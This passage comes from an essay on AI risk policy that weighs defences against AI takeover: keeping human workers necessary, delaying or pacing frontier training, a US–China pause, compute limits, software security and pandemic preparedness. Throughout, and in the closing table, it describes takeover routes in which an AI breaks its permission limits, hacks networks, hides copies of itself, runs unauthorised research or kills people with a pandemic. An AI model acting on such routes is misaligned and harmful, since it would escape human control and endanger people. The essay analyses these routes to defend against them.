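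Competition would make it hard to limit the use of robots, since any company or country that refused them would fall behind those that used them. Even under the AI Futures Project's plan for avoiding a takeover, which severely limits robot production, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Those workers might be able to shut down the power stations, but only if some of them had jobs that let them do it.

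Keeping people necessary protects better against extinction than against loss of control. An AI that needs engineers has a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them govern. Agent-5 and Sable both gain power while they still need people.

An AI's dependence on human workers isn't a complete safeguard against extinction either. The AI might keep only the workers it needed and kill everyone else, or kill everyone because it didn't care whether it survived or had misjudged its ability to survive without people.

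### Slowing automated AI research

Slowing automated research would delay the takeover routes that depend on an AI being far more intelligent than people, since automated research is how AI might become superintelligent. It would do less against a large population of near-human AIs that already had the access they needed. Companies might keep giving authority to existing models during the slowdown. The extra time would help against these AIs only if people used it to improve security or take other precautions.

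In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

#### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident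 had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft.

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect, and got a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

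The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the researchers lose only the new model's extra help. For a much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's, suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster (an illustrative figure). In six weeks without it, the researchers would fall behind by about two and a half days' work, which they could make up in slightly less time once they had the model. If all research stopped, they would fall behind by the full six weeks.

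The estimate also counts only the delay in capabilities. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the risk might fall by more than a delay of two or three days would suggest. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how much ground Anthropic could lose to its rivals, which can happen without much change in the date when somebody develops a dangerous AI.

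#### Longer and repeated delays

A delay has more effect if it recurs. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates how much such waits would postpone two milestones, assuming the waits began in January 2027 and applied to every small model improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

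| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Gould and Bostock say the delays are fairly short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days of delay, even if all research stopped during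 each one.

Limiting computing power could have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record what all their chips are doing, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

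A limit on the wrong quantity would be easier to evade. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would help, but less than other measures. They point out that a company could probably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being as dangerous as any other model.

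Writers disagree about how long a delay must be. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as arguing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but conclude that his present proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The US could not wait that long alone without losing its lead, because American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. The lead would then last longer, but probably not for many years.

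#### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project proposes an agreement between the US and China. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation and not a forecast, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system of AI regulation the linchpin of the plan.

In *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the US and China first agree to temporarily pause AI capabilities research, and the rest of the world joins them. Each country declares its computing infrastructure. All new training runs then stop, probably under a verification system that lets data centres run existing models but not train new ones, and a long negotiation follows. The plan doesn't rely on trust, because each side's newest computers are kept where the other could reach them, and a government that broke the agreement would risk losing its own.

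Ten years, unlike three days, would give people time to learn how to align advanced AI and to strengthen most of the other defences considered here. But even with this slowdown, society would be transformed. In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. AI systems would have many opportunities to acquire authority in such an economy, so the plan would still need limits on what they could control.

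Plan A also depends mainly on counting chips. One critic objects that it would not stop researchers from finding a much more efficient way to train AI. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI will need very little computing power, somebody could develop it without a declared data centre. People might also find better ways of using existing models, making them more useful without new training. The agreement would also have to come soon, because the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a treaty takes time to negotiate even when both governments want one.

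A stricter alternative, known as Plan S, would halt the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out such a treaty. The paper concedes that the US would give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but argues that a race would be worse. The summary of Plan A warns that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the longer it lasted, the more time secret projects would have to succeed.

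Governments could build the means to halt dangerous AI development before they agree to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed for a halt on demand. Building it in advance would shorten the response to any later warning sign. For illustration, if preparations took two years and the halt itself took a month, a government that had already prepared could act on a sign that gave it only six months. But an off switch might never be used if the AI's admirers controlled it, as in *AI 2027*.

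### Defences that work whoever attacks

Some defences don't require anyone to decide whether AI is misaligned. Fixing software flaws protects a hospital from criminals, foreign governments and AI systems, so even people who think a takeover is impossible can support this work.

Better software security makes it harder for an AI to hack into systems or break limits on its permissions. It helps more when the AI needs several particular networks than when any one of many is enough. If the AI needed only one of 100 networks, and each resisted attack 99% of the time, it would get into at least one 63% of the time. If it needed ten particular networks, and each resisted only half the time, it would get into all ten about 0.1% of the time. These figures are illustrative and assume that the attacks succeed or fail independently. Good security is therefore more likely to stop an AI from seizing many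 important systems than to stop it from hiding a copy of itself somewhere.

Even if defenders get a new model before attackers do, many organisations take months to install patches. Security also has no effect on an AI that people have willingly put in charge.

Pandemic preparedness includes early detection, protective equipment, clean indoor air and faster production of vaccines. It would help against natural diseases as well as deliberate ones. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology in general, because they think some threats, including biological weapons, look much easier to create than to defend against. That is a serious objection to relying on preparedness alone, but a weaker one to preparing at all, since even partial protection could keep essential services running and leave more survivors.

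Pandemic preparedness would also matter at different stages in different scenarios. If people already had good defences of their own, Sable would gain less from its pandemic, because the survivors would depend less on AI for treatments. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the attack comes after AI has taken over the government. Independent local supplies would then help more than a national system, because a public health service that took instructions from the attacker would not save many people.

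### The interventions compared

The latest useful times below are for preventing the step in question. Some measures could still save lives later.

| Intervention | Step affected | Routes covered | Latest useful time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking nanotechnology | Making a new weapon or replacing human labour | Those that use it to win; on others, only what follows control | Before an AI can develop it | Easier routes probably open first |
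| Limiting settings, tools and permissions | Gaining access and authority | All, including gradual handover | Before AI systems have enough access to win | Delegation is profitable, and an AI may break the limits |
| Detecting misuse of computing power | Running hidden copies or unauthorised research | Those that begin with secret activity inside an AI company | Before the AI can run elsewhere | Misses an AI that uses only what people give it |
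| Keeping people necessary | Becoming self-sufficient | Mainly direct extinction | Before machines can run AI production alone | Competition, and an AI can rule the people it needs |
| A single six-week training delay | Improving AI through research | Those through superintelligence | Before the new model speeds up research | Other research continues |
| Repeated waits and limits on research computing | Improving AI through research | Those through superintelligence; extra time on others | Before AI research is fully automated | Modelled delays range from weeks to about a year |
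| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Improving AI through research and expanding its industry | Those through superintelligence; extra time on others | Early enough to negotiate before AI research is fully automated | Needs both governments, and may miss research that uses few chips |
| Software security | Gaining access by hacking | Digital routes, and any on which an AI must break its restrictions | Before the AI controls the systems | No help when people grant access |
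| Pandemic preparedness | Using disease to kill or weaken people | Direct attack, and takeovers that begin with a pandemic | Before the AI controls the response | Defence may be harder than attack |
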